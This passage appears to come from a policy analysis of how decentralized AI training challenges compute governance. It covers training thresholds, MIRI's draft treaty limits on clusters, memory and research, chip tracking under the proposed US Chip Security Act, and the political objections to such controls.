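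Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models governments can regulate through large data centers. Rules that depend on finding those data centers can't reliably cover models that a decentralized network could train without them. Judging by the public runs, this currently includes models trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Rules for frontier models are unaffected, but a treaty that regulates runs of 10²² FLOP would have a serious problem. The limit will rise if the networks grow, and Epoch AI expects them to produce larger open models that trail the frontier.

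Ansari discusses a researcher named Mueller's more sceptical view that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all computing infrastructure. The public runs don't support so broad a claim, since most of their computing took place on powerful GPUs that few people own. But Ansari thinks frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

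### Lowering the size limit

One response is to cover smaller sites, as *Article V* does with its limit of 16 H100s. Its notes explain that, at 50% of their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. That many chips also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the limit by accident.

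The draft also covers smaller groups of chips if they work together, because *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It defines a cluster to include chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Each run in the comparison table used chips that would have counted as a cluster under that wording. The rule could be hard to enforce, because an inspector who finds one small node may not be able to tell which cluster it belongs to.

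In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. A site is now covered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the amount in 16 H100s), even if their computing speed is below the limit. MIRI's simulations suggest that a secret frontier run would then need five times as many nodes and cost nearly twice as much. The reasoning fits the public runs, where memory determined who could take part. A single Covenant-72B server, with roughly 1.5 TB, would exceed both limits. But the predicted cost increase is as uncertain as the other estimates for thousands of nodes.

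Small limits are hard to enforce, and they also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall just as fast:

16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6 H100s.

After three years it would be below a single chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

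*Hyperdimensional* argues from the other side that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit on training compute covers more and more startups and other small developers. Raising the limit would spare them but also exempt increasingly capable models.

MIRI proposes restricting research as well. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* lists "distributed or decentralized training methods" among the restricted subjects, along with methods designed for consumer hardware. An international body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Nearly every technique in the public runs would fall under this article, including DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and Pluralis's compression.

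Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. The restriction comes late for decentralized training, because the main methods and much of the code are already public. It could slow further progress, but it could also hinder companies that use the same methods to cope with hardware failures or electricity shortages at one site. It would also give up a benefit that Kryś and colleagues hope for, training on private data that never leaves its owner.

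### Counting chips instead of sites

A decentralized run needs at least as many chips as a centralized one, so governments could track the chips wherever they are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends this, along with forensic accounting, whistleblower protection, and limits on clusters' memory and computing power. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful because decentralized runs still need as many chips.

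Ansari rates cloud companies' usage records as ready now, and chip registries and software that checks a chip's location as achievable in the near term. Meters built into chips to count their operations would help most with dispersed training, because they would work at any site. But by the estimates Ansari cites, they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

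The closest official measure is the US Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could verify chip locations. This account comes from Foster, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

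Congress is considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense act, whose final text is due in December 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to introduce the first requirements. Rehman also objects that it allows "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for, instead of random ones. A related bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports passed the Senate in May (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

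Both bills are about smuggling rather than decentralized training. The Chip Security Act covers chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it wouldn't apply to a network of machines that stayed in the United States. Tracking only new chips would also leave out those already sold. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips too, through sales records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence agencies.

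Gaming cards are another gap. More than half of Pluralis-8B's nodes used them, but *Article V* calls for governments to monitor only sales above the equivalent of one H100, and only with "reasonable effort". This gap is probably small for frontier training, because MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. Replacing 100,000 H100s would therefore take 300,000 to a million consumer machines, before any loss of efficiency.

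The political objections are harder to answer with calculations. Usage records can expose customers' business secrets, and a chip registry could help an oppressive government. Countries that import chips may not accept controls that give the United States power over their computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement they propose could also enable authoritarian abuse, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

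Governments could also accept that some capable models will escape control and prepare for them. Kryś and colleagues call for more research on making society resilient to such models, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve in the meantime. The public runs have so far stayed well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues reply that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to create than to defend against.
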